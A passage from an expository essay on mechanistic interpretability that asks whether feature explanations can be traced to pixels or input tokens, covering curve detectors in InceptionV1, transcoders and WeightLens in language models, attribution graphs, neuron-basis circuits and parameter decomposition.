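The first four arguments concern only which images make the units fire. They all measure the same response with different images, so they aren't four independent confirmations, but each makes up for a weakness in another. For example, the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 in layer 3b include many clocks, so someone who had seen only those might have called it a clock detector. Drawings of plain curves rule that out, because they can raise the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

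The evidence is less clear for weak activations. Unit 379 fires in about 11% of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated the unit. Images that activated it strongly almost always showed curves. But when each level of activation was weighted by how often it occurs, clear and imperfect curves accounted for only about 55% of the unit's total activation. Some of the rest came from images with faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The team attributed the remainder to further labelling errors and noise, which is plausible but harder to check.

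In the drawings, barely visible changes to a curve also sometimes shift the unit's activation by several standard deviations. The label "curve detector" predicts the unit's general behaviour but not these shifts. An exact trace to the pixels would predict them, because it includes everything that affects the unit.

The argument from how the network builds the unit is the one that invites a regress, because it explains curves by earlier curves and lines, and we can then ask what those are. Here the chain is short enough to follow. First-layer Gabor filters feed edge detectors in the second layer. The third layer assembles these into lines and tiny curves, which layer 3a assembles into larger ones. Layer 3b then combines the lines and curves from 3a into the curve detectors. At every stage, the later unit has positive weights from units that match its shape at each point along it. We can therefore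 replace "early curve detector" with an arrangement of lines, and "line" with an arrangement of edges, until only the weights on colours are left.

That procedure can't confirm how later layers use the unit, because the unit's connections to those layers run in the other direction, toward the network's 1,000 outputs. The names of those outputs come from the people who labelled the training photographs.

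### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) test the whole chain at once in *Curve Circuits*. They use a small program to fill in hand-set weights for all five layers, from the pixels to the curve detectors. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says the original circuit has about 50,000 weights.

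A person could hardly choose 50,000 numbers one by one. The program is short because the neurons come in families whose members respond to the same shape in different orientations. For example, one rule that takes the angle as an input can generate every line detector. Someone who understands one member of a family therefore understands the others.

Cammarata and colleagues compared the hand-made curve detectors with the natural ones on artificial curves, and report that the hand-made neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. Nanda says that putting the hand-made neurons into InceptionV1 "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He gives no figure, and his list of open problems includes measuring how much performance hand-made detectors can recover.

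This result bears on both the circle and the regress because, in the hand-made network, "line detector" is only a name for a set of weights that lead back to the pixels. If someone replaced every name in the program with a meaningless symbol, as Drew McDermott recommended, the program would produce the same weights and the final units would still detect curves. The test also catches mistakes that a check on one layer would miss. If the researchers had badly misunderstood how the network detects lines, the error would have carried through to the curve detectors, and comparing them with the natural ones would probably have revealed it.

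The comparison has gaps, however. The natural detectors respond to curves in many colours and textures, and the hand-made ones are less robust to changes in either. Nanda lists colour as a possible improvement. Olah and colleagues concede that their seven arguments don't rule out a rare second kind of image that activates the natural detectors. If such images exist, a network built from the known procedure would not respond to them, and testing it on drawings of curves would not reveal the omission.

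Two networks can also respond alike for different reasons. The hand-made network shows that this procedure is enough to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same procedure is the pattern of its own weights, many of which remain unexplained. Nanda proposes a more direct test, causal scrubbing. It replaces activations inside the original network with activations from other images wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. If the unit's response changes a lot, the explanation has left something out. Nanda expects that adapting the test to images would take considerable work, because it is hard to control precisely what an image contains.

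### Shorter paths to the pixels

The curve detectors took months of work. Hamblin and colleagues wanted a program that would find such circuits automatically and reach the pixels every time. Their method begins with one target unit and asks how much each earlier kernel matters to it. A kernel is the grid of weights between one earlier channel and one later channel. The score that worked best for a kernel is

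S = (1/HW) Σ |a · ∂f/∂a|.

Here f is the target unit's response to an image, and a is the kernel's contribution at one position of a map with height H and width W. The derivative ∂f/∂a is the rate at which the response changes with that contribution, so each term estimates the effect of removing the contribution. The program adds up the scores over many images, keeps the highest-scoring kernels and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't retrain the remaining weights, so every weight in the circuit comes from the original network.

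Hamblin and colleagues applied this to several networks, including AlexNet, an image classifier with fewer layers than InceptionV1. In one example, a unit in AlexNet's third convolutional layer depends on 12,864 earlier kernels, but a circuit with only 13 of them produces activations that correlate highly with the original ones. One diagram can show the whole circuit, from the pixels to the unit. This trace is short, though each of the 13 kernels is a grid of between 9 and 121 weights.

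The circuits for other units are much harder to reduce. Hamblin and colleagues extracted circuits for 896 units in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. In a version of the network trained to have many small weights, every unit's activations kept a correlation above 0.99 with the originals when half of its kernels remained. With fewer kernels, the results varied increasingly between units. Some kept most of their original pattern of activation with 0.1% of their kernels, while others lost most of it.

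The correlations may also be somewhat too high, because Hamblin and colleagues calculated them on the same 2,000 photographs they had used to choose the kernels. Even when the correlation is high on ordinary photographs, errors can be large on a few unusual ones. Drori found a related problem in language models, where a small circuit can do well on the inputs used to extract it but follow a different rule from the full model.

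A circuit for one unit or class can also leave out its competition with others. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* compares circuits for different categories and finds that they share anywhere from under 1% to over 99% of their circuitry. It hypothesizes that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. If so, a diagram of only the dog pathway may correctly show which parts excite the dog unit but fail to explain why the network classifies a difficult photograph as "dog" rather than "cat".

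### How much of InceptionV1 have researchers traced?

There are only ten curve detectors. The 3,000 or so neurons that Olah's team understood well in 2020 were also spread unevenly across the network. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* defines early vision as the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons. The team understood 80% of these, or about 850. The other 2,150 or so were in the later layers, where they made up about a quarter of the roughly 9,000 neurons.

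The gaps are therefore largest where explanations must pass through the most layers. A dog or car unit depends on many units in the middle of the network, and most of those had no secure label. Every unit still has a definition in terms of pixels, but researchers could not yet give a readable explanation by going through the network one layer at a time. Olah likewise wrote in his slides that "no human being understands any non-trivial neural network".

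Even the figure for early vision includes units that researchers understand to very different degrees. They have written whole articles about the curve detectors but spent only a few minutes on many other early units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe their families of neurons as ad hoc, and some as mere categories of convenience. Layer 3b also has units that no short description fits. Some seem to be early steps toward detecting parts of animals but still respond to many other things.

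Gorton later filled in some of the gaps by applying sparse autoencoders to the same five layers. One second-layer neuron that the original team couldn't classify turned out to combine several features, including brightness gradients in different directions, colour contrasts and complex Gabor filters. A neuron in layer 3b that preferred boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a detector for fur boundaries. Gorton also found curve detectors for orientations that none of the known curve neurons covered. She calls her report very early, presents these findings as examples, and doesn't estimate how much of the network researchers now understand.

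More recent work suggests that counting neurons may not be the right way to measure progress. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the network stores a curve's orientation as a position on a single continuous shape, or manifold. In their account, each curve detector responds to part of this manifold, so the detectors are not separate features.

A simplified version shows how this could work. Suppose the network represents a curve at angle θ by two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. As θ goes from 0 to 360 degrees, these trace out a circle. A neuron with weights cos φ and sin φ then computes

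cos φ · cos θ + sin φ · sin θ = cos(θ − φ),

which is highest when the curve's angle θ equals φ. Ten neurons with ten values of φ would look like ten curve detectors, although all of them use the same two numbers. The manifold in InceptionV1 is more complicated. It also includes components that repeat more than once per full turn, like cos 2θ, and these allow other patterns of response.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues find such shapes with an autoencoder that groups directions into blocks and uses either all of a block or none of it. They first tested it on artificial data made by adding together circles, spheres and other known shapes. The three versions of this autoencoder recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The data matched the method's assumptions, so the result mainly shows that it works when those assumptions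 hold. But if Fel, Jacobs and colleagues are right about InceptionV1, the separate curve detectors that Gorton added to the family may be further readings from the same manifold.

The induction works equally well for neurons, directions and blocks of directions, because all of them are known functions of a layer's activations and therefore of the pixels. So tracing them to the pixels doesn't help us choose which to use as the parts of an explanation. We could trace randomly chosen directions just as exactly.

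### What a trace to the pixels leaves open

The induction answers the objection that the regress might never end, because in an image network the chain always reaches the pixels. In principle, we could also replace every label with its definition, as we did with A and B in the four-pixel network. If both points are right, the explanation is more than names that refer to other names.

Tracing C to the pixels replaced two intermediate units with a shorter statement, but removing the labels can also make an explanation much longer. The first four layers of InceptionV1's early vision have 64, 64, 192 and 256 channels. Even if we ignore positions in the image, a unit in layer 3b can receive a signal from the three colours along up to 3 × 64 × 64 × 192 × 256 routes, or about 600 million. For a unit deep inside a real network, we usually have to choose between a readable account that uses labels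 and an exact one that is too long to read.

Readable accounts are approximate, and their errors can build up. If each layer's description captured 90% of what the layer contributes and these fractions multiplied, about 59% (0.9⁵) would be left after five layers and about 10% after the 22 layers of InceptionV1. This is only a rough model. A ReLU step can remove small errors, as C's threshold did for black-and-white images, but it can also turn a small error into a larger one by making a unit fire when it shouldn't, or the reverse. Researchers can keep errors from building up by checking each layer's description against the network's real activations. But to find out whether the descriptions work together, they have to run the whole chain, as Cammarata and colleagues did for five layers. Nobody has done the same for a dog or car unit.

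An exact trace would still leave us with a function of pixel values, with no reference to cars. We can relate such a function to the concept of a curve, because a radius and an angle specify a curve well enough for a program to draw it. "This unit responds to curves" is therefore a claim about patterns of pixels, which we can compare with the unit's definition or test on thousands of drawings. No similar specification covers all photographs of cars, which show vehicles of many shapes from every side, in any light and often half hidden.

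Labels change from one kind to the other around the middle of the network. Unit 406 in layer 4a, just after the curve detectors, at first looked like a curve detector with some confusing extra responses. Photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Whether to call it a detector of tilted circles or of cups is partly a matter of judgement, and the pixel definition is the same either way. To justify the label "cup", or "car" for a later unit, researchers need photographs that people have already recognised as cups or cars.

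## In language models, can explanations be traced to the input words?

Tracing a language model's feature back to the input leads to words, whereas in an image network it leads to amounts of red, green and blue. In principle the trace always exists in both kinds of network, because the weights determine every step from the input onwards. It may be easier to read in a language model. Someone who learns that a feature responds to "kowski", "chenko" and "owicz" can tell without pictures that it has to do with Eastern European surnames.

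### Models with attention only

A language model divides text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A table called the embedding replaces each token with a list of numbers, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2. Each layer reads this list and adds its own output to it, so at any depth the list is the sum of the token's original list and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, another table, the unembedding, converts the residual stream into a score for each possible next token.

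Between these tables, attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers consist of heads that copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. MLP layers contain neurons much like those of InceptionV1 and process each position separately.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied small models without MLP layers. If a model has no layers at all, we can multiply the embedding by the unembedding and get a single table, which gives the amount by which each current token raises the score of each possible next token. In such a table, "Barack" raises the score of "Obama". One attention layer adds a second term. Leaving out biases and a rescaling step, the score is

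score(next) = D(current, next) + Σₕ Σₛ Aₕ(s) · Cₕ(s, next).

D is the table just described. Aₕ(s) is the share of head h's attention that goes to token s, where s is any token read so far. Cₕ is a table for head h, found by multiplying the embedding, the head's weights and the unembedding.

Suppose the text so far is "keep that in", and a head gives 0.7 of its attention to "keep". With invented values of 0.5 for D(in, mind) and 4 for C(keep, mind), the score of "mind" is 0.5 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.3, if we ignore the other heads and tokens. The same head may also help to complete "keep it at bay", so C(keep, bay) might also be 4. But C ignores the current token, so the head wrongly adds 2.8 to the score of "bay" after "keep that in". Elhage and colleagues found such errors in many heads by reading the tables.

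The attention shares also come from a table that relates tokens to tokens, so this account of the model contains no hidden features to name. It is the special case that Olah's 2022 note on variables compares to a function in a computer program describable by its arguments and return value alone. The circularity objection concerns labels for intermediate units, so it doesn't apply here.

In a model with two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first has written. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley". A head in the first layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "urs" carries a record of "D". When "D" appears again, a head in the second layer attends to the position with that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction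 head. They tested this account on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

Even here, a complete account is far too long to read. A single Cₕ table for a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues write that there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery" about their one-layer model, but they compare understanding it to understanding a large database, whose entries nobody can hold in their head all at once.

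### Why MLP layers block the method

The formula works because, once the attention shares are fixed, each token makes a separate contribution to the score. With an MLP neuron, the contributions may not be separate. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(u + v − 1), where one token supplies u and another supplies v. If one of these is 1 and the other is 0, the output is 0. If both are 1, the output is 1. A table with one entry per token would have to list 0 for each token, and adding those entries would give 0 for the pair. Language models mostly use smoother functions than ReLU, but these cause the same problem.

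The method still works at both ends of the network. Elhage and colleagues show that the sums entering the first MLP layer expand into contributions from tokens, and that the neurons of the last MLP layer affect the output scores through a simple table. Between these two layers, the effect of one MLP layer on the next depends on which neurons are active. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard model's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so Elhage and colleagues think we can understand less than a third of the parameters without explaining the MLPs.

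### Transcoders and the attribution formula

Transcoders, the substitute layers with many features, only a few of which are active at once, offer a way to trace explanations to the input words. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained them to imitate the MLP layers of GPT-2 and two other models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Every transcoder feature has two lists of numbers. Its encoder vector, e, determines what the feature reads from the residual stream x, and its decoder vector, d, is what the feature adds to the stream when active. A later feature j has the activation

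zⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + bⱼ),

where the dot means that we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The stream x is a sum, and each earlier feature i has added zᵢdᵢ to it. Multiplying out, we find that feature i contributes

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

to the sum of feature j at the same token. The first factor, zᵢ, depends on the text. The second factor depends only on weights and is the same for every text.

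In an invented example with only two numbers in the stream, the later feature has e = (1, −0.5) and a bias of −1. An earlier feature for Polish surnames has d = (0.5, 0.2), so its connection to the later feature is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Another earlier feature, for English surnames, has d = (0.3, −0.6), so its connection is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

| Text | Polish feature's activation | English feature's activation | Total contribution | Later feature's activation |
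|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear Polish surname | 5 | 0 | 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A clear English surname | 0 | 4 | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 1.4 |
| A doubtful Polish surname | 2 | 0 | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 0 |

If we had seen only the first text, we might have called the later feature a detector of Polish surnames. From the connection of 0.6, we know before running any other text that English surnames excite it too. Dunefsky and colleagues use a similar example to explain why they prefer transcoders to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder leaves the original MLP in place between two features, so the strength of their connection changes with the text.

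The last row of the table shows a limit of the formula. The Polish feature contributes 0.8, but the bias outweighs it, so the later feature is inactive. Dunefsky and colleagues leave out the later feature's bias and assume that the feature is active. Each feature still applies a ReLU, which makes a chain of several steps nonlinear even though a single step between features is linear.

The same calculation ends the chain at the input tokens. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary gives a list of the tokens that excite the feature most directly. Dunefsky and colleagues call this a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2, the list began with "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski".

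### Labelling features without seeing examples

With de-embeddings, researchers can test whether weights can support a label independently of the examples that activate a feature. Dunefsky and colleagues picked nine features at random from the ninth of GPT-2's 12 layers. They traced each feature backwards and wrote down a label before looking at any text that activated it. While labeling, they could use the feature's activations on numbered passages but could not read the passages.

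One trace started from a passage that strongly activated a ninth-layer feature. Some of the largest contributions came from features whose de-embeddings were variants of a semicolon. Others came through attention heads from features at earlier positions, for years and for an opening bracket. Another contribution came from a seventh-layer feature with no clear label, whose strongest connections led back to two first-layer features, one for Eastern European surnames and one for English surnames. The researchers guessed that the original feature fires on semicolons in academic citations, and the passages confirmed this. They had not noticed the comma that often stands between surname and year, but it had almost no effect on the feature's activation.

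| Label from the trace | What the passages showed | Verdict of Dunefsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| "Told" or "said" in an interview | The same | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Only forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Sciences as subjects of study, including chemistry and economics | Failure |
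| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A feature that depends on local context, with much more varied examples | Failure |

The researchers counted five successes, two near-successes and two failures. One success was the correct guess that a feature was "largely uninterpretable" and sometimes fired on Cyrillic text. Nine features are too few for a reliable success rate, and the researchers judged their own guesses. Still, the test bears on the circularity objection because they labeled the features from weights, activation values and lists of tokens before checking the examples, which could have shown the labels to be wrong.

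The transcoders also failed to reproduce the "caught" feature's activations accurately. In the original model, the feature's activation was about 20 in "He was caught" but only 0.8 in "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the earlier MLP layers, the values were about 16 and 9. Most of the difference was lost, so a trace through the transcoders can't fully explain why the original feature responds so differently to the two sentences.

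A trace can also go through an attention head, by passing the later feature's encoder vector back through the head's weights. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model has to complete the year with a number above 37. Earlier researchers had found that the eleventh MLP layer matters for this task. The strongest weight-based connections from that layer's features led back, through one attention head, to first-layer features for two-digit numbers. Only 100 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so the weights would be unlikely to lead there by accident.

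### How many features reach the tokens?

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, turned this kind of tracing into a program, WeightLens, that describes features without a person or another language model. It works through the layers from first to last and repeats three steps for each feature:

1. It compares the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token, and keeps as candidates the tokens whose scores stand far above the rest.
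2. It computes the weight-based connections from all features in earlier layers. Where a connection is unusually strong, it adds the earlier feature's tokens to the candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps only those that activate the feature.

The method uses the model's weights to select candidate tokens, then tests them in a separate run of the model. The tokens that pass form the feature's description. The process is recursive, since a feature in layer 20 can inherit tokens from a feature in layer 18, which may have inherited them from layer 5. The chain contains no unexplained names because every description consists of tokens.

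A feature for the word "all" in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, shows why the program needs the second step. The tokens with the strongest direct connections to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of them activates it, so the direct connections alone would be misleading. The feature also has a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18, whose direct connections are to "All", "all" and "ALL".

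WeightLens found a validated description for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. By this standard, those are the shares of features whose explanations can be traced to tokens.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues had a language model judge descriptions of about 250 features per layer of Gemma. For features that don't depend on context, the descriptions WeightLens did produce matched or beat those that language models write from examples. They were generally better at helping the judge write new text that activated the feature. The model-written descriptions did better on a measure of whether the feature stays inactive on text that doesn't fit the description, which suggests that WeightLens's token lists often leave out part of what a feature responds to.

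For example, one feature in layer 3 fires on Python code that uses a plotting library. An earlier feature for words like "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, but the later feature doesn't activate when the model reads one of those words alone, so WeightLens rejects them. WeightLens keeps "receptor", which does activate the feature. The resulting description is true but leaves out most of what the feature detects.

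Features like this fail because the program tests each token separately. Suppose a feature receives 0.6 from a surname and 0.6 from a year, with a bias of −1. Either token alone gives −0.4, which doesn't activate the feature, but together they give 0.2, which does. Both tokens therefore belong in the explanation, but each fails the test. Relaxing the test would let in a lot of noise. A feature in layer 21 for insects that live on plants, for example, also has a strong connection from a feature for lists of frequently asked questions.

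In Gemma and Llama, though not in GPT-2, the share of features with a token description falls in the middle layers and partly recovers later. Most features in Gemma's layer 12 depend heavily on context. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suspect that the way Gemma and Llama encode word positions makes the connections less linear. Where WeightLens produces no description, the model-written labels also tend to be poor, so many of these features may be hard to describe by any method.

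Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a companion program, CircuitLens, for features that depend on context. It takes 100 passages that activate a feature and finds the earlier tokens that contributed most through attention heads. It hides the other words and groups the passages by the heads and features that contributed. A language model then describes each group. One feature in layer 12 fired on such varied words that its activations showed no clear pattern. The contributing tokens showed that these words referred to something already mentioned, or followed a pointer such as "this" or "the former". Examples alone would probably not have revealed this. However, the method again needs a dataset, and it needs another model to write the label.

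### Attribution graphs

One can also ask why a feature was active in one particular text, rather than describe it for all texts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) answer this with attribution graphs, diagrams of the steps from the tokens of one prompt to the model's next token. They shorten these chains of steps by using a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers.

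In one example, an 18-layer model correctly continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the first letter of each word, then to features that promote "DAG", and then to the output. In Dunefsky's formula, the strength of each link is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Here the weight is the sum over all direct routes between the two features, including those through attention heads. As long as the attention shares stay fixed, the strengths of the links into a feature add up exactly to its value before the activation function.

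The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore remove the less influential parts, which typically reduces the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and lowers the amount of behaviour explained by 20%. The smaller graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. They then group similar features and give each group a name, such as "say DAG". A path that reaches the tokens may therefore still pass through labels that the researchers chose and that could be wrong.

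Some paths don't reach the input tokens. When the transcoder's features replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. To make the graph match the original exactly, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which hold the transcoder's errors on the given prompt. An error node has outgoing links but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for it. A chain traced back to an error node therefore stops in the middle of the network, at a list of numbers with no label or explanation.

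The graphs that Ameisen and colleagues build also don't show why a head attends to one token rather than another. Like Elhage and colleagues before them, they hold each head's attention shares fixed at the values they had on the prompt, so the graph shows only what information the head moved. In the acronym example, "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where other heads attend, which the method can't show. In a task like the repeated name, the most important step is finding the right place to copy from, and a graph of this kind would not show how the model does that.

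A graph that matches the model's output may still describe a different mechanism from the model's own. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by changing a feature's activation in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. The two mostly agreed qualitatively, with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced a public version of the software, says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

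A single graph for all prompts, built from the weights alone, would be better. Ameisen and colleagues tried to build one but encountered interference, the useless connections that arise because features overlap. On a single prompt, most features are inactive, so their useless connections are multiplied by zero, but a table of weights includes them all. One remedy is to count connections more heavily when their features are often active together in a large body of text. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the adjusted weights can differ greatly from the original ones and depend on the text chosen. Ameisen and colleagues did use the weights to explain how the model adds small numbers, so interference is not equally serious everywhere.

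### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Error nodes exist because a transcoder only approximates the model. Tracing the model's own neurons avoids them, but most researchers had thought this would produce unmanageably large circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges that belief with experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

The first experiments tested subject–verb agreement, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". To test a circuit, the researchers set every neuron outside it to its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of this preference, and setting only those 200 to their averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same performance. Earlier comparisons had made neurons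 look worse, partly because they used the output of the whole MLP layer, where the neurons have already been mixed together. Circuits based on that output needed about 100 times as many units.

Arora and colleagues then asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name.

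These edits are good evidence that the 23 neurons matter, and in roughly the way the names suggest. They are weaker evidence about the other 234, which Arora and colleagues left out of the diagram partly because their descriptions were less meaningful. The researchers also chose how strongly to change each group. The names are still loose. For example, one neuron in the "Dallas" group is described as "primarily Houston". A language model had written all the neuron descriptions earlier, so any errors in them carry over to this trace.

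The circuits are also still too large for a person to read easily, as Arora and colleagues acknowledge. They report that *ADAG*, a follow-up from the same year, largely addresses this with a program that groups the neurons and describes the groups automatically. That would save labour but add another layer of machine-written labels to check.

### One prompt or every prompt?

Tracing one prompt explains why a feature was active in that case. It explains the feature in general only to the extent that the trace would stay the same for other prompts. In Dunefsky's formula, the connection between two features at the same token is a fixed number. In an attribution graph, the corresponding weight includes the attention shares for that prompt. Arora and colleagues also hold the neurons' nonlinear steps fixed at their values for each input. The attention shares and these values can change with another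 prompt, which can change the links in the diagram.

Researchers can look for links between features that hold across contexts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the two kinds of trace for the "all" feature, using the prompt "The team completed all". The strong connection from layer 18 appeared both in the weights and in the graph for this prompt, where there were also links that depended on the preceding words. They take this as evidence that the strongest weights hold across contexts, though they can't guarantee it. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes another approach, which is to take the features from one graph and test them on related prompts in different contexts. That project began with several days of annotating activations by hand.

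Arora and colleagues repeated one of their edits on 50 questions about state capitals. Changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could make the model name the state instead of its capital in a majority of the questions. So that neuron's role goes beyond Dallas, at least for questions worded the same way.

Other features seem to have no single explanation. CircuitLens grouped passages by the heads and features that had activated a given feature. Features in Gemma's first layer had 1.05 groups on average, so nearly all of them become active in only one way. In layer 7 the average was 4.5. These averages depend on the settings of the grouping program, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues think they could improve. But if the layer 7 average is even roughly right, a trace from one prompt will usually show only one of several routes by which a feature in that layer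 can become active. To explain the feature, we would need a trace for each route and some reason to think that we had found them all.

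## Can a network's parts be found in its weights before anything is labelled?

A trace explains a feature only after someone has chosen that feature, and researchers usually choose from units found in activations, such as sparse autoencoder directions. They are also more likely to study directions they can name. If the real explanation is in the weights, the weights might also show which parts the network has. Researchers could then find the parts before labelling them, so the labels couldn't influence the choice of parts.

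### Features of the activations, features of the model

A 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, argues that methods like sparse autoencoders tend to find "features of the activations" instead of "features of the model". A feature of the activations is any pattern that helps to describe the numbers in a layer. A feature of the model is a unit that the network's own computations use. The post gives several invented cases in which they differ:

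- A network receives two numbers, x and y, and every point (x, y) in its data lies on a complicated curve. The network processes x and y separately and never uses the curve. Its activations still follow the curve, so a method that studies only activations will find it.
- A layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Training pushes a sparse autoencoder to keep few features active. One feature per object means one active feature at a time, while separate features for colour and shape would mean two. The autoencoder therefore finds "red square", which the network doesn't use as a unit.
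- Ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads a single weighted combination of their outputs. The other nine independent directions in the layer are by-products. The outgoing weights show which direction matters, but the activations don't.

One reader of the post objected that one could change a suspected feature and check whether the output changes as expected, which would expose a curve that the network ignores. This test helps less with the coloured shapes, because changing "red square" would affect the output even if the network reads colour and shape separately. Another reader thought "red square" was a harmless mistake, because anyone who looks at the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together can recover the effect of "red", and people may find several levels of description useful. The reply was that raw neurons would also meet this standard, since their activations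 contain everything the network uses, and the task is to work out which combinations it uses.

Transcoders take more of the computation into account, but they can make the same mistakes. If a layer only rotates the unused curve, a transcoder that imitates the layer can still cut the curve into segments. Defenders of the post's argument conceded that it isn't decisive, and invented cases can't show how often these mistakes occur in real networks.

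Neurons offer a way around the problem, because the architecture fixes them before anyone collects an activation. Cammarata argues that they are also the right units. Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in a version with the same size and training data and ordinary architectural improvements. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge a language model's neurons by what they add to its output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron adds "John" in two unrelated facts, one about who wrote a Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatic description of the text that activates this neuron didn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

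We can find neurons without labelling them, but the evidence that they are the right parts still depends on naming them, because "easy to interpret" and "unrelated concepts" are judgements about labels.

### Splitting the weights into components

Apollo Research was already trying to split the weights themselves. In parameter decomposition, as researchers now call it, a program writes each table of weights W as a sum:

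W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each component consists of two lists of numbers, which *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes as a reading direction v and a writing direction u. For an input x, the component computes v · x and adds that multiple of u to the output. The remainder Δ, which training keeps small, holds whatever the components miss, so the components and Δ always add up to the original weights.

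Different sets of components can add up to the same weights, so the sum alone doesn't determine the components. For example, suppose a layer copies two input numbers to two outputs. Its weights can be split into one component for each number, or into one that responds to the sum of the two numbers and one that responds to their difference.

| Input | Outputs of the two components in split A | Outputs of the two components in split B |
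|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (4, 0) and (0, 0) | (2, 2) and (2, −2) |
| (3, 3) | (3, 0) and (0, 3) | (3, 3) and (0, 0) |

Parameter decomposition selects the split that needs fewer components on each input. That is split A if the data consist of inputs like (4, 0) and (0, 5), and split B if they consist of inputs like (3, 3) and (2, −2). The weights are the same in both cases, so which parts it finds depends on the data.

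Shi and colleagues describe how the method developed. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed on any one input. It uses attributions to estimate which components matter. Each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, so the method soon needs a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) uses smaller components of the form uvᵀ and learns which ones are unnecessary by weakening them at random. These methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some in superposition. Researchers also used the stochastic version to find induction heads in a toy transformer and applied it to one layer of GPT-2, but not to a whole language model.

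Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took that step with a version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). For every token, an auxiliary network gives each component c an importance gᶜ between 0 and 1. The program then builds altered weights

W′ = Σ mᶜuᶜvᶜᵀ, with gᶜ ≤ mᶜ ≤ 1.

A component with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, while the program may set one with an importance of 0 to any strength from 0 to 1. In simplified form, training minimises

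D(f(x | W), f(x | W′)) + β Σ (gᶜ)ᵖ,

where f gives the model's predictions, D measures how much they differ, and β and p control the penalty on importance. The program chooses some of the strengths m at random. It chooses others by searching for those that do the most damage.

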